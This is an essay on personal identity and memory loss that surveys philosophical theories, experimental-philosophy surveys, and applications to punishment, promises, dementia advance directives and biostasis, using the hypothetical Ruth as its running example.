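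*The Brave Officer Rides Again* (2018) gives Olson some unexpected support by considering temporary amnesia. Suppose Ruth loses nearly all her memories on Tuesday and recovers them on Thursday, while still remembering Wednesday in the hospital. Thursday's Ruth is strongly connected to both Monday's and Wednesday's, but Wednesday's is hardly connected to Monday's, so the relation is not transitive. The paper argues that the best way for a psychological theorist to fix this also undermines her appeal to brain transplants. If so, the theorist can't use both the real patients and the imagined transplants against Olson.

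### Enough of the same brain

Someone who thinks that Ruth goes with her transplanted brain, but also that she survives total amnesia, may prefer to say the brain is what counts. The best version of what Parfit calls the Physical Criterion requires that enough of the brain survives to be the brain of a living person, and that there is no branching. It doesn't require the rest of the body, since people can survive losing much of it. It doesn't require the whole brain either. H.M. lost tissue from both sides of his brain, and K.C. had widespread brain damage, but each still had the brain of a living person.

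The brain view gives a simple explanation of why H.M. and K.C. seem to have survived, and it covers more extreme cases too. Parfit's narrow psychological view also requires the same brain, so the two views usually agree. But if a person's brain lives on while she loses every memory, belief, desire and trait in one night, brain theorists think she survives and narrow psychological theorists think she does not.

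The objection is that a brain seems to matter because of what it does. Parfit compares the normal cause of psychological continuity to natural eyes. If artificial eyes gave a blind person the same visual experiences just as reliably, we might hesitate to call this seeing, but it would be just as good. Similarly, it is unclear why Ruth should want her original brain tissue if something else could carry her mental life forward, or what the tissue would preserve if it carried none of that life. A brain theorist can fairly reply that this argument is about what Ruth has reason to want and leaves open which future person is her. But then her brain could guarantee her survival without guaranteeing anything that most people want from survival.

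### An unbroken capacity for experience

The British philosopher Barry Dainton and Gustafsson explain personal identity in terms of consciousness itself. Gustafsson calls two experiences phenomenally connected when a person has them together in one conscious state, as when she hears the end of one note in a tune together with the start of the next. Overlapping connections of this kind make up a stream of consciousness, and on this view a person continues to exist for as long as her stream does.

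The view fits Parfit's case of the patient who stays in agony while a surgeon changes his memories, because nothing in the patient's stream of consciousness marks a point where one person would end and another begin. It also avoids the problem of shared beliefs, because Lefty's philosophical paper could not join Lefty's and Righty's experiences in a single conscious state.

The main problem for the view that a person survives as long as their stream of consciousness continues is dreamless sleep, when the stream seems to stop. Dainton answers that only the capacity for experience must continue, and a sleeper still has it. A person can therefore survive a dreamless night or an operation under anaesthetic, even if they lose every memory in the process. Gustafsson answers that the stream itself continues, with the first experience on waking following directly from the last one the night before.

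Dainton's answer raises the question of what makes a sleeper's capacity the same one she had when awake. If the capacity is the same because the same brain supports it, his view comes close to a brain theory. The two would still differ about a living brain that has permanently lost the ability to produce experience. Gustafsson avoids this problem but has to explain how a stream can continue through several hours without experience. Many people will also feel, as Locke would have, that a bare ability to have experiences is not enough for Ruth to still exist once everything else about her is gone.

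Clive Wearing may seem to be a counterexample, because he kept reporting that he had only just become conscious. Servais and colleagues describe similar reports from three other patients with severe amnesia after inflammation of the hippocampus. One felt as though he had just woken from a three-minute nap. Another said, "I feel like I'm re-existing today". The researchers suggest that these patients may be unable to link one conscious moment to the one before. If this is literally true, their streams of consciousness would break repeatedly while they were awake, and Gustafsson's view would need to bridge those gaps as well as sleep.

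The reports are weak evidence of such breaks. The patients stayed awake and responsive, and they could finish a sentence about how strange they felt, which would be difficult if experience did not carry over from one second to the next. They had more likely been conscious all along and forgotten it. Someone who forgets the last few minutes will naturally conclude that she has just woken up, but she can be wrong about that and still be the same person she was before.

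## What do people judge when memories are lost or only a few survive?

It seems obvious that H.M. was the same man after his operation, and nearly as obvious that a stranger with five of Ruth's memories is not Ruth. Arguments about memory and identity depend heavily on such judgements, and philosophers have usually relied only on their own. Over the past two decades, researchers have asked thousands of people about similar cases.

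### Losing every memory

In a 2005 experiment by Blok, Newman and Rips, participants read about Jim, a man in the near future who needs a brain transplant after a car accident. In one version he is psychologically the same afterwards, and in another he has lost his memories. Participants judged whether the transplant recipient was still Jim. Strohminger and Nichols report in *The essential moral self* (2014) that people were more likely to say he was no longer Jim when his mind had changed than when only his brain tissue had.

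Rips and other colleagues later took away the human body as well. In their story, described by Tierney, Howard and colleagues in *How Many of Us are There?*, Jack's brain ends up in a robot. Participants tended to think the robot was still Jack only if the brain had kept Jack's memories. The brain was Jack's in both versions, so these answers don't fit a theory on which anyone with enough of Jack's brain is Jack. They don't fit Olson's view either, since a robot is not a living animal.

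Nichols and Bruno, in *Intuitions about personal identity* (2010), asked participants what a future person would need in order to be them. According to Tierney and colleagues, whose chapter Nichols co-wrote, over 70 per cent mentioned psychological features such as memory or personality traits. Participants then considered the claim that a future person could be them without having any of their memories, and over 80 per cent disagreed.

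Taken literally, that answer implies that at least one memory is required, but not whether more are. Someone who agrees with the Nestor passage that one memory is enough would disagree with the claim, and so would someone who thinks a person needs thousands. The claim also mentions memories in general, so some participants may have been thinking of facts and skills as well as experiences. K.C. kept many facts and skills after losing all memories of his experiences.

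### Expecting pain

Nichols and Bruno got a very different answer when they adapted Williams's story about torture. They asked participants to imagine an operation that would permanently remove their distinctive thoughts, memories and personality traits, after which doctors would give them a series of painful injections. Participants overwhelmingly agreed with the sentence "you will feel the pain", which suggests they thought they would survive with no memories.

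The wording may have encouraged this, because the sentence calls the patient "you", as Williams's warning did. Tierney and colleagues offer another explanation. They think people think of themselves in two ways, as a collection of traits and as something closer to a living organism. A woman who remembers something that happened to her at twelve sees it from the inside, however much she has changed since. When she imagines future pain, she likewise doesn't consider what her character will be by then.

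To test this, they had 132 people read either that a person's core characteristics change a great deal or that they stay much the same. The participants then rated how anxious they would be about a root canal in a week or in a year. Their anxiety depended heavily on the date but not on what they had read. In a similar experiment, 182 people imagined that they had cheated in an exam. Those who had read that people change thought they deserved less punishment if the cheating was a year old, but not if it was a week old.

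Neither experiment was specifically about forgetting. But if the explanation is right, the answers about pain are weaker evidence than they seem, because people who imagine an injection without considering what will be left of them have not judged that they would survive total amnesia.

Berniūnas and Dranseika (2016), in *Folk concepts of person and identity*, defend the judgement that people survive, and present new evidence that people do not regard psychological continuity as necessary for survival. They argue that "person" and "same individual" are separate ideas in ordinary thought. Someone could believe that the patient is still Jim but no longer a person. If so, people may answer differently when asked whether a future *person* would be you than when asked whether you will be there.

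### Moral character against memory

Strohminger and Nichols compared memory with other parts of the mind. In their first study, 148 Americans each read one version of a story about Jim, who has a partial brain transplant. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "The transplant recipient is still Jim" from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement), with 4 as neutral. The average rating was 2.3 when Jim's mind was unchanged, 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects, 3.7 when he had lost his memories of his own life, 3.7 when he had lost his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his moral conscience.

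Memory loss therefore made people less willing to call the man Jim, but the average response was still slight agreement. This is a much weaker result than the 80 per cent in Nichols and Bruno's survey. Some participants also seem to have thought memory mattered only because of its effects. One wrote that Jim could not remember anything he had learned growing up, so he would have a different personality and "would be a different person".

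The second study came closer to the question of which memories count. Strohminger and Nichols asked 209 Americans to imagine pills that each permanently removed one thing from someone's mind. The participants rated 62 such changes on a scale from 0 per cent, "They're the same person as before", to 100 per cent, "They're completely different now". Some of the averages were:

| What the person loses | Average rated change |
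|---|---|
| Ability to recognise loved ones | 69.0% |
| Traumatic memories | 65.5% |
| Empathy for the suffering of others | 64.3% |
| Cherished memories of time with parents | 53.4% |
| Nearsightedness | 32.0% |
| Knowing how to play the piano | 29.5% |
| Memories of commuting to work | 21.7% |
| Knowing how to ride a bike | 20.4% |

Moral traits scored 60.7 per cent on average and memories 39.2 per cent, but scores for different memories varied widely. Losing traumatic memories scored higher than losing empathy, while losing years of journeys to work scored lower than no longer needing glasses. So if Ruth kept her memory of her father's funeral and lost a hundred train journeys, most participants would presumably say she had changed very little. This somewhat supports weighting memories, as Max More proposed, instead of counting them equally.

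Participants rated how much difference each loss would make on its own, so the percentages are not shares of a person's identity. The figures for traumatic memories and cherished memories of parents add up to 118.9 per cent.

In a later study in the same series, 79 Americans imagined meeting a friend after 40 years and rated how much certain changes would alter his "true self". Faded childhood memories scored 48.5 per cent, compared with 70.6 per cent for becoming cruel and 74.1 per cent for becoming racist.

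Strohminger and Nichols (2015) studied relatives of people with dementia. According to a summary by Molouki and Bartels (2017), relatives who saw moral changes in the person thought that person had changed more than relatives who saw changes in memory or other cognitive abilities did, and their relationships suffered more. These relatives were judging someone they knew well, so the result is hard to dismiss as a product of strange fictional examples. But a woman who says that dementia has made her husband a different man is still talking about her husband, and may mean only that he is very unlike the man she married.

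### Choosing who has been reborn

People rely on memory much more when they have to identify somebody. In White's *Establishing Personal Identity in Reincarnation* (2015) and a 2016 follow-up, participants decided which of several candidates was a dead person reborn, when each candidate shared one feature with the deceased. According to Dranseika's *Memory as evidence of personal identity*, the participants were Americans and Indian Jains, and they preferred candidates who had the dead person's memories or bodily marks.

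Participants thought that remembering an experience, even a trivial one, was better evidence than remembering facts or skills. For example, they rated remembering seeing a shoe for the first time above remembering the names of a shoe's parts or how to mend one. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to Ruth's case, in which only a few scattered episodes survive.

But White's design makes one memory look more powerful than it is. In the story, one of the candidates is certain to be the dead person, so participants only have to pick the most likely one, and a single clue can be enough. They might have answered very differently if it had been possible that nobody in the village was the dead person. The choice also concerns evidence of identity rather than what identity consists in.

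Another result suggests participants may have reasoned this way. Strohminger and Nichols asked 318 Americans to suppose that a man's soul had moved into a new body, and to rate from 1 to 7 whether various features would go with it. The average for his memories was 4.26, barely above neutral. People who would use a memory to identify someone reborn may not think that everyone reborn keeps their memories.

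Dranseika tested what makes such memories convincing. He asked 100 people from Britain and the United States to imagine persuading a tribe that an associate was its dead chief reborn. They thought claiming to remember events in the chief's life and describing them would be about as convincing as imitating his character or tattooing a birthmark where the arrow that killed him had struck. They then rated different versions of the memory claim on a seven-point scale. Describing the event in detail raised the rating by 0.97 points, and choosing an event that few people knew about raised it by 0.79. Saying "I personally remember this event" instead of "I just know that this happened to me" raised it by only 0.41.

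So participants were impressed mainly by information that the associate could not easily have got another way. An associate who only knew where Ruth hid her sister's ring would presumably impress them almost as much as one who remembered hiding it.

Dranseika also gave Parfit's story of the Japanese woman and the Bronze Age warrior to 300 people. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the likelihood that she was the same person as the warrior at 3.54 on average, or 3.00 if they had first considered other explanations, such as telepathy. Participants who believed in reincarnation gave an average of 4.77, and those who believed death is the end gave 2.47. Ratings of whether she really remembered the warrior's life correlated strongly (0.78) with ratings of whether she was the warrior, as one would expect if people ordinarily use "remember" as Butler did, only for one's own past.

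### Very different, or somebody else?

The main objection to this research is that "same person" can mean either numerical identity or similarity. Starmans and Bloom (2018), in *Nothing Personal*, argue that many experiments don't distinguish the two senses, so they don't support conclusions about what people think numerical identity requires.

The scale in the pill study is easy to criticize, because a man can become "completely different" while remaining the same man. Asking whether somebody is "still Jim" can be ambiguous too. People who knew Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his skull, said that he was "no longer Gage", but they presumably did not think that a stranger had taken his place.

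In a reply, De Freitas and colleagues (2018) defend the stronger reading, that people believe moral goodness defines a person: "Eliminate this quality, and you eliminate the person." Kevin Tobia found that judgements of identity depend on whether someone's morals have changed for the better or for the worse. The stronger reading would explain this, because only a change for the worse removes the goodness. But similarity might also explain it, if people see kindness as more typical of someone than cruelty.

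Vilius Dranseika, Nichols and Strohminger tested the objection in Lithuanian, which has separate expressions for numerical and qualitative sameness. They conclude that when people call a morally altered person dramatically different, they mean that he is "qualitatively transformed, but numerically intact", according to the abstract in *New paper co-authored by Vilius Dranseika*, a notice from INCET, a university ethics centre. Their conclusion carries particular weight because two of them wrote the original study of moral change. *One—But Not the Same*, a paper on the same ambiguity, reports two pre-registered studies, with methods fixed in advance, that also support the objection.

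The Lithuanian test was about moral change, not amnesia. But in the 2014 study, losing one's conscience had a bigger effect than losing one's memories, and the bigger effect turned out to be about similarity. The effect of memory loss on the same question is probably also about similarity, at least in part. The robot story is harder to explain this way, because the choice is between Jack and a machine that contains his brain, and it is less natural to hear the question as asking how much Jack has changed.

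Experiments on duplication also raise doubts about whether people mean numerical identity when they judge that someone is the same person. *Putting your money where your self is* (Woike, Collard and Hood, 2020) asked people to imagine splitting into two, and many identified with both resulting people. In a scenario from a study by Weaver and Turri, a machine copied a man called Derek and sent the copies to two planets, where one hugged his mother and the other his wife. Seventy per cent of participants said that Derek had hugged both women. If they meant numerical identity, their answer implied that one man was in two places at once.

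De Freitas and Rips (2024), in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, think that most people don't really believe this. In their experiments, most participants identified with only one of the two people if there was any reason to prefer one. Even when the copies were identical, fewer participants accepted both after thinking about practical consequences, such as whether both could share a bedroom with the original's spouse. Many first answers to such questions, including those about Ruth, may therefore change on reflection. Someone might readily agree that a woman with five of Ruth's memories "is Ruth in a way" but be unwilling to give her Ruth's house.

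### Has anyone varied the amount?

None of these experiments varied how many experience memories a person kept. Jim and Jack kept their memories or lost them, Nichols and Bruno asked about having none, and White gave each candidate a single matching feature. So the results don't show whether people's judgements would change gradually or suddenly as Ruth went from 1,000 memories to five.

Woike and colleagues varied how much of a person survived, not just how much memory. They told 704 Americans that a travel accident would split them into two people. Five things would be divided between the two: body, personality and psychology, memory and knowledge, friends, and possessions. A random stranger supplied whatever either one did not inherit. Participants then divided $100,000 of compensation between the two people.

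Participants gave more to whoever inherited their memory and more to whoever inherited their psychology, and these two effects were about the same size. Body, friends and possessions had no significant effect. Participants also identified slightly more strongly with a person who had inherited more of the five features, but the correlation was only 0.10, which accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in their answers. However, memory always went to one person as a whole, so nobody had to judge someone with a small part of it.

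A closer parallel comes from an experiment by Finlay and Starmans, which De Freitas and Rips describe. Doctors repair a man called Tom's damaged brain with tissue from a dead donor. Most participants did not think that Tom's identity had changed when he received 75 per cent of the donor's brain tissue, but most did when he received all of it, so the majority view changed somewhere in the last quarter. Participants were judging amounts of brain tissue rather than memories. They may have assumed that Tom's memories went with the tissue he lost, because the new tissue, unlike the duplicate cells in Parfit's Physical Spectrum, came from somebody else.

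### What a survey could establish about a threshold

Suppose researchers ran the missing experiment and asked 1,000 people about women who had between zero and 1,000 of Ruth's memories. The combined results could easily mislead us about how each person judges. If everyone had a sharp minimum, and these minimums were spread evenly from 1 to 1,000, a quarter of participants would call the woman Ruth at 250 memories, half at 500 and three quarters at 750. The graph would slope smoothly even though nobody's opinion was gradual. If instead everyone became slightly less confident with each lost memory, and answered "no" once their confidence fell below half, at 500 memories, the graph would drop suddenly at that point even though nobody believed that one memory made the difference.

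Researchers would therefore need to collect each person's answers across the whole range and offer more choices than "yes" and "no". A rating in the middle of a scale could mean that the participant is unsure, that she thinks the woman is partly Ruth, or that she thinks there is no answer. Only the last is Parfit's view of such cases. Strohminger and Nichols cite research in which people judged that someone can survive "partially", which makes sense for psychological connectedness but not for numerical identity.

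Philosophers disagree about how much such results would matter. If Olson is right, a majority who believed that Ruth went wherever her memories went would be mistaken about what kind of thing she is, just as people can be mistaken about biology. Believers in souls could say much the same. The American philosopher Robert Nozick took nearly the opposite view. Woike and colleagues quote his claim that each person's own weighting of features helps to determine "his own actual identity". On this view, if her childhood memories were all Ruth cared about in herself, that would be relevant to whether a later woman with five of them was Ruth. But the later woman might care about different things, and it is hard to see why either Ruth's opinion or hers should settle who she is.

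Ordinary judgements matter most if, as Noonan thinks, the vagueness lies in the words "same person", because those words get their meaning from how people use them. Suppose nearly everyone who understood the question said that a woman with 900 of Ruth's 1,000 memories was Ruth, and that a stranger with five was not. Any acceptable way of making the words more precise would have to fit both answers, so it could not require 950 memories or treat five as always enough. The survey could not find an exact minimum between five and 900, because we would expect widespread disagreement about those cases if the words were too vague to set one.

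## If no number settles identity, does the number of surviving memories still matter?

Suppose the words "same person" are too vague to settle whether a woman with 300 of Ruth's thousand memories is Ruth. On the night before the illness, Ruth still has decisions to make about that woman, such as whether to leave her money or to accept some pain now to spare her worse pain later. Parfit thinks Ruth can decide sensibly without knowing whether the woman will be her, because in his view personal identity is not what matters in survival. The phrase "what matters in survival" refers to the relation to a future person that justifies caring about that person's future as one's own.

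### When one person becomes two

Parfit's main argument uses the brain division that Gustafsson adapted for Wholly, Lefty and Righty. Parfit imagines being one of identical triplets. An accident fatally injures his body and his brothers' brains, so surgeons divide his brain and put half into each brother's body.

If the surgeons had transplanted one half of the patient's brain and destroyed the other, he would have survived, since people do survive strokes that disable one hemisphere. When both transplants succeed, he could be one of the two resulting people, the other, both or neither. Parfit assumes that the two halves of the brain are exactly alike, so nothing could make the patient one rather than the other. He can't be both, because they are two people, who might play tennis together years later without recognising each other. Parfit concludes that the patient is best described as neither.

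If identity were what matters, the patient should dread the operation almost as much as death. But his relation to each of the two resulting people is the same as if the other transplant had failed, in which case he would have survived. Parfit compares anyone who regards division as death to someone who regards taking a drug that could double his years of life as death.

Parfit sums this up in a formula for personal identity, PI = R + U. R is psychological connectedness, continuity or both, with the right kind of cause. U is uniqueness, meaning that R holds between the earlier person and only one later person. Uniqueness depends on what happens to somebody else, so he thinks it can add only a little to the value of R. Division might be slightly worse than ordinary survival, because both resulting people would want to write the same book and love the same woman. It might also be slightly better,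 because one could become a novelist and the other a philosopher.

Each of the two people has every memory that Parfit had, so a shortage of memories can't be why neither is him. In Ruth's case there is only one later woman, and the number of surviving memories affects R. If R is what matters, that number can matter to Ruth even if it doesn't determine who the later woman is.

David Lewis rejected Parfit's conclusion. According to Parfit, Lewis held that two people share their stages before the operation and separate afterwards. On Lewis's view, each of them survives, so identity and what matters always occur together. Parfit thinks this distorts the concept of a person too much, because it implies that two people shared his body before the operation. On either view, someone about to divide has no reason to expect anything like death.

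A more serious difficulty is that the argument shows only that R is as good as ordinary survival. Some philosophers think that only a further fact, such as the persistence of a soul, could give people a reason for special concern about their own futures. If there is no such fact, they can conclude that nobody has such a reason. Parfit calls this the Extreme Claim. He thinks people can reasonably accept or reject it, and he admits he has found no argument that refutes either side. What follows about how much Ruth should care therefore assumes that R gives her some reason to care.

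### Keeping 5, 50 or 95 per cent

The two relations that R combines can give different results. Suppose that at forty Ruth has 1,000 memories, beliefs, desires and other features, and that she gradually replaces some of them over thirty years, so that at seventy she still has 95, 50 or 5 per cent of the originals. At forty, she learns that she will have ten hours of pain at seventy unless she accepts some pain now. She would accept up to ten hours of pain now to prevent ten hours of pain tomorrow. The table shows the most pain she should accept now to prevent the pain at seventy, on three views.

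| Share kept at seventy | Concern follows connectedness | Continuity is enough | Both count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5 hours | 10 hours | 9.75 hours |
| 50% | 5 hours | 10 hours | 7.5 hours |
| 5% | 0.5 hours | 10 hours | 5.25 hours |

The third column never changes because even in the last row Ruth loses less than 0.03 per cent of her features a day, so the chain does not break. An illness that did the same damage in one night could break it. Someone who thinks continuity is enough would still say ten hours for a woman who keeps 95 or 50 per cent, since half the normal number is enough under Parfit's rule. For a woman who keeps 5 per cent, the rule does not settle whether 50 connections can continue the chain. The answer would be ten hours if they can, and otherwise only whatever Ruth would do for any stranger in pain.

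If concern is proportional to connectedness, there is no threshold at which it drops sharply. A later subject with five of Ruth's thousand features would justify three minutes of pain, and a sixth feature would add 36 seconds.

Parfit rejects the view that only continuity matters. He imagines knowing that in two days the only experiences he remembers will be tomorrow's. The chain of memory would be unbroken, but most people would deeply regret losing all their memories of their past lives. They would also regret ceasing to love the people they love now, or losing their strongest aims. This shows that people value connectedness, but it doesn't show that they should care less about someone they are less connected to. Ruth would also regret going blind, but she wouldn't care less about pain she would feel afterwards.

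He also rejects strict proportion, the idea that keeping half the ordinary amount of connection would be half as good as ordinary survival. He calls it "too crude", because it also matters which features survive. If hypnosis rid him of his untidiness, laziness, fear of flying, nicotine addiction and all his memories of a wretched life, he would be much less connected to his earlier self, and better off. Parfit assumes that neither connectedness nor continuity matters more than the other, but he denies that their importance could be exactly equal, so the last column is only an illustration.

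### Is it irrational to neglect a distant self?

Parfit (1982), in *Personal Identity and Rationality*, argued that people may care less about times in their future to which they are less connected, though many philosophers have held that a rational person cares equally about every part of her future. This differs from caring less about a time just because it is far away. Caring less because of weaker connections would make little difference over five months, and perhaps none over five years, but more over fifty.

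One reply is that every part of Ruth's future is equally hers. Parfit accepts this but thinks it is trivial. In one sense, his children, his distant cousins and the birds outside his window are all equally his relatives, since they all share an ancestor with him. It doesn't follow that he must leave them equal shares of his money.

Parfit's positive argument is weaker. In 1982 he relied on the principle that people may reasonably give a relation less weight when it holds more weakly. In *Reasons and Persons*, he calls this a bad argument and credits the objection to the philosopher Shelly Kagan. An opponent can say that connectedness within an ordinary life is an exception, and citing the general principle doesn't show otherwise. In the book, Parfit appeals instead to a case in which he will have a day of pain tomorrow and another in forty years. Connectedness is one of his two reasons for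 caring about his future, so he thinks it can't be irrational to care less about the later pain, when there will be much less connectedness. But the case gives no new argument against an opponent who thinks this reason stays equally strong as connectedness weakens.

If Parfit is right, imprudence can be criticized as immoral even when it isn't irrational. He imagines a boy who starts smoking although he knows it may give him a painful death fifty years later. The boy hardly identifies with the man who will suffer, so his choice may not be irrational. Parfit says it is morally wrong, because people ought not to do to their future selves what it would be wrong to do to others. He thinks this strengthens the case for stopping the boy, since people generally accept a right to prevent serious wrongdoing but not a right to prevent foolishness. Weak connections would therefore give Ruth less self-interested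 reason to protect the woman of seventy, but they would not permit Ruth to harm her.

### Old crimes and old promises

Parfit suggested in 1973 that a convict who is only weakly connected to himself at the time of his crime deserves less punishment, and perhaps none. He calls such a convict the criminal's "later self", meaning that the connections are weak, not that the convict is a numerically different person. In a later example, a ninety-year-old man who deservedly won the Nobel Peace Prize confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty. Parfit thinks the man may no longer deserve punishment. The state could still have reasons to detain some convicts that don't depend on desert, such as preventing new crimes or deterring other people.

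Unlike Locke, Parfit thinks that someone who has forgotten a crime can still deserve punishment for it, and that changes of character matter more than memory. If the prize-winner remembered the brawl perfectly, his case would be much the same. If he had forgotten it but still attacked policemen when drunk, few people would want to let him off.

Parfit also thinks his view helps to explain statutes of limitations, the laws that prevent prosecution after a certain time, and why they may not cover very serious crimes. To use invented figures, if only a tenth of the connections remain and deserved punishment shrinks in proportion, a crime that deserved twenty years in prison now deserves two, while one that deserved six months now deserves about 18 days, which may not be worth a trial. But if no connections remained, even a murderer would deserve no punishment, so the view doesn't support prosecuting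 every old murder. Parfit acknowledges that these laws have other grounds too.

Parfit compares the later self to an accomplice, whose guilt depends on how deeply he was involved. The comparison is imperfect because an accomplice contributes something to the crime, while the man of ninety contributed only by having been the man of twenty, as Parfit agrees he was. A better reason for mercy may be that the old man has repudiated what he did and lived well since, which we can judge without counting connections.

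Parfit considers how a promise is affected when either the promiser or the recipient changes. Someone who has changed greatly may be less bound by what she promised long ago. A great change in the recipient may also weaken the promise, but she can prevent this by asking that the promise of help also cover "all your later selves". It is less clear that the promiser can bind her own later selves, since people can ordinarily bind only themselves.

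Parfit's main example is a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. He signs a document that can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he does ask, she should regard him as a corrupted later self. In middle age he loses his ideals and asks her to consent. Normally, the person who received a promise can release the other from it, but his wife may feel that only the young man she married could release her, and that he no longer exists.

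The middle-aged husband may remember every word of that conversation, but he has lost his ideals. Counting only his memories would therefore leave out what matters to his wife.

### Changes a person wants

In *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3*, Max More agrees with most of Parfit's account of identity but denies that concern for a future self must shrink with connectedness. He imagines two futures, several decades away, in which someone keeps 40 per cent of her present features after weighting. In one, she has shed traits she disliked and gained abilities she wanted. In the other, she has lost much of her good nature and many of her abilities. If concern followed connectedness alone, she would have to care equally about both. He thinks her concern for the improved self can reasonably exceed 40 per cent, because that self is closer to the person she wants to be.

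In More's view, there are two other reasons to care about a future self more than in proportion to our psychological connections with it. People may value their lives as wholes, since only someone who looks decades ahead can raise children or finish a long project. They may also want to grow, which requires them to change. But he still wants some of his present features to last, and he agrees with Parfit that continuity is not all that matters.

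More notices that the share of surviving features can be measured against either the earlier self or the later one. Suppose Ruth keeps 950 of her 1,000 features and gains 4,050 new ones. She has kept 95 per cent of her earlier self, but those features make up only 19 per cent of her later self. More wants the first figure to be high and doesn't mind if the second is low. A 95 per cent rule that doesn't specify which self to measure against could treat a woman who has learned a great deal as if she had nearly disappeared.

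Concern can also increase connectedness. More takes this idea from the philosopher Jennifer Whiting, who compares caring about one's future self with making friends. A person starts with small wishes for a friend, such as wanting her to finish her book, and later comes to care about the friend's welfare in general. If Ruth at forty makes plans for her old age and later carries them out, each plan is a connection that wouldn't exist if she hadn't cared. Since the number of connections depends partly on how much she cares, it can't be the only thing that determines how much she should care.

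More and Parfit disagree less than they seem to. Parfit says only that people *may* care less when connectedness is weaker, and his hypnosis example already allows that some losses are welcome. More admits that Parfit might hold only this weaker view. More's arguments count mainly against the view that concern *must* shrink in proportion to connectedness. They also give better reasons for wanting to become a certain person than for caring about that person's pain. If Ruth will be kinder at seventy, she has more reason to look forward to being seventy, but ten hours of pain will hurt her just as much as if she had become mean.

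### Refusing treatment for a later self

In dementia, the answer to how many connections must remain can affect whether a patient lives. An advance directive is an instruction about medical care that a person gives in case she later becomes unable to decide for herself. *Advance Directives* (Carter, 2022) discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom the neurosurgeon Andrew Firlik met as a medical student. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no apparent order, and was one of the happiest people Firlik had ever known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked what doctors should do if Margo had earlier signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia.

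Suppose Ruth signed such a directive at sixty. At eighty-five she has five memories of her earlier life, enjoys music and the garden, and catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would easily cure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, Rebecca Dresser argued in 1986 that a patient whose psychology has changed drastically may be a new individual. If so, Ruth's directive has no more authority over this patient than a neighbour's would.

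This argument needs a threshold for how much psychological continuity identity requires, and Buchanan's *Advance directives and the personal identity problem* examines theories that set it at different levels. If the threshold is high, Ruth ceases to exist while the patient can still talk, form attachments and make choices. The patient is then a new person, and Ruth has no right to refuse treatment for her. If the threshold is low, Ruth survives until very little of her mind is left, and by then the patient may not be a person at all. Buchanan takes what he calls a "compromise position", holding that permanent unconsciousness and neurological dementia destroy some of the preconditions for being a person, so nobody has to choose between the earlier person's wishes and a new person's life.

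In a later book, Buchanan and Dan Brock proposed that a person who becomes a nonperson keeps "something like a property right" over what happens to that nonperson, much as people may decide what happens to their corpses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it controversial to extend this right from corpses to conscious beings, who can still enjoy things such as a garden.

Dowie (2024), in *When Suicide is not a Self-Killing*, notes that on Parfit's view a refusal of treatment would not be self-determining if the patient had lost psychological continuity. But dementia usually develops slowly, so continuity need not break on any single night. Parfit's rule also gives no answer for the late stages, when very few connections carry over from one day to the next. Someone who uses his theory to set aside the patient's directive must therefore add a minimum number of connections, which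 Parfit never gave.

The dispute doesn't have to be about identity. The philosopher David DeGrazia points out that losing the capacities of a person doesn't necessarily end someone's existence, because human beings might essentially be minds of a simpler kind. Dworkin, in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, also held that personal identity survives dementia. He thought the directive should prevail because it expresses critical interests, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains are interests in having what one values come about. He distinguished these from experiential interests, which are interests in enjoying things. Critical interests can outlast the person's awareness of them. It makes sense to look after a dead sailor's beloved boat for his sake, and Dworkin thought it made just as much sense to spare Margo a life she had considered degrading.

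Dresser objected that a decision about treatment can affect only the patient's present and future. In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) argues that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and participate in their lives. Carter reaches a similar conclusion by asking what the patient authentically prefers now. In simple cases, where a painless treatment would save the patient's life, Carter thinks decision-makers should overrule the directive. Carter draws partly on the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, who argued that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, even if they need help to act on their values.

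Jeff McMahan comes closest to treating concern as a matter of degree. He accepts that the same individual survives dementia, but argues that people's special concern for themselves at other times should weaken as their psychological connections weaken. Ruth at sixty and Ruth at eighty-five then have almost separate interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would still follow the earlier Ruth's wishes if the patient were no longer a person, because those wishes belong to the longer and more unified part of her life. He also doubts that a severely demented patient has a strong interest in staying alive. Jaworska, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, replies that survival matters more to the patient than a tidy life story does to her earlier self, since a few years of senility at the end can do only limited damage to a successful life.

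DeGrazia suggests that the earlier Ruth would have more reason to care about the patient if she had seen dementia as part of her life story. Jaworska finds this odd, because nobody gains a reason to treat a stranger's future as her own by including the stranger in her story.

By grading concern, Ruth's doctors can consider how strong each interest is without first finding a minimum number of memories, though this doesn't settle whether to prescribe the antibiotics, which is a yes-or-no decision. The case for treating her seems stronger the more she enjoys her life and the easier the treatment is. It would be just as strong if she had lost her last five memories, and much weaker if she had kept 500 but was in constant distress.

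### Waking with part of a memory

Biostasis means preserving a body or brain in the hope that future technology can revive the person. Nobody has been revived yet, but someone deciding whether to try it has to consider how much must survive to make it worthwhile. *Beyond Memory*, an essay that applies the ideas of More's dissertation to biostasis, distinguishes short-term memory, which depends on continuing brain activity and fades within minutes, from long-term memory, which depends on durable changes in the brain's structure. Only long-term memory is likely to be preserved, so even after a very successful revival, the person would probably not remember the last moments before preservation.

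In the essay's extreme case, someone wakes with no memory of facts or events but still has her skills, temperament and sense of humour. This would be a tragic loss, but on the essay's view she might have survived more fully than someone who remembered everything but whose character had completely changed. Survival comes in degrees, with "no sharp threshold".

Whether this is right affects which choices are rational. Suppose Ruth can pick one of two methods of preservation. The first gives her a one-in-ten chance of waking with 95 per cent of her psychological features, and the second a one-in-five chance of waking with 50 per cent. If the value of survival is proportional to connectedness, the second is slightly better, since a fifth of 50 is 10 and a tenth of 95 is 9.5. If continuity is enough, and half the connections preserve it, the second is twice as good. But if survival requires 60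 per cent, the second is worthless to her. People who agree about all the neuroscience could therefore still choose differently, depending on whether they think survival is a matter of degree or has a threshold.

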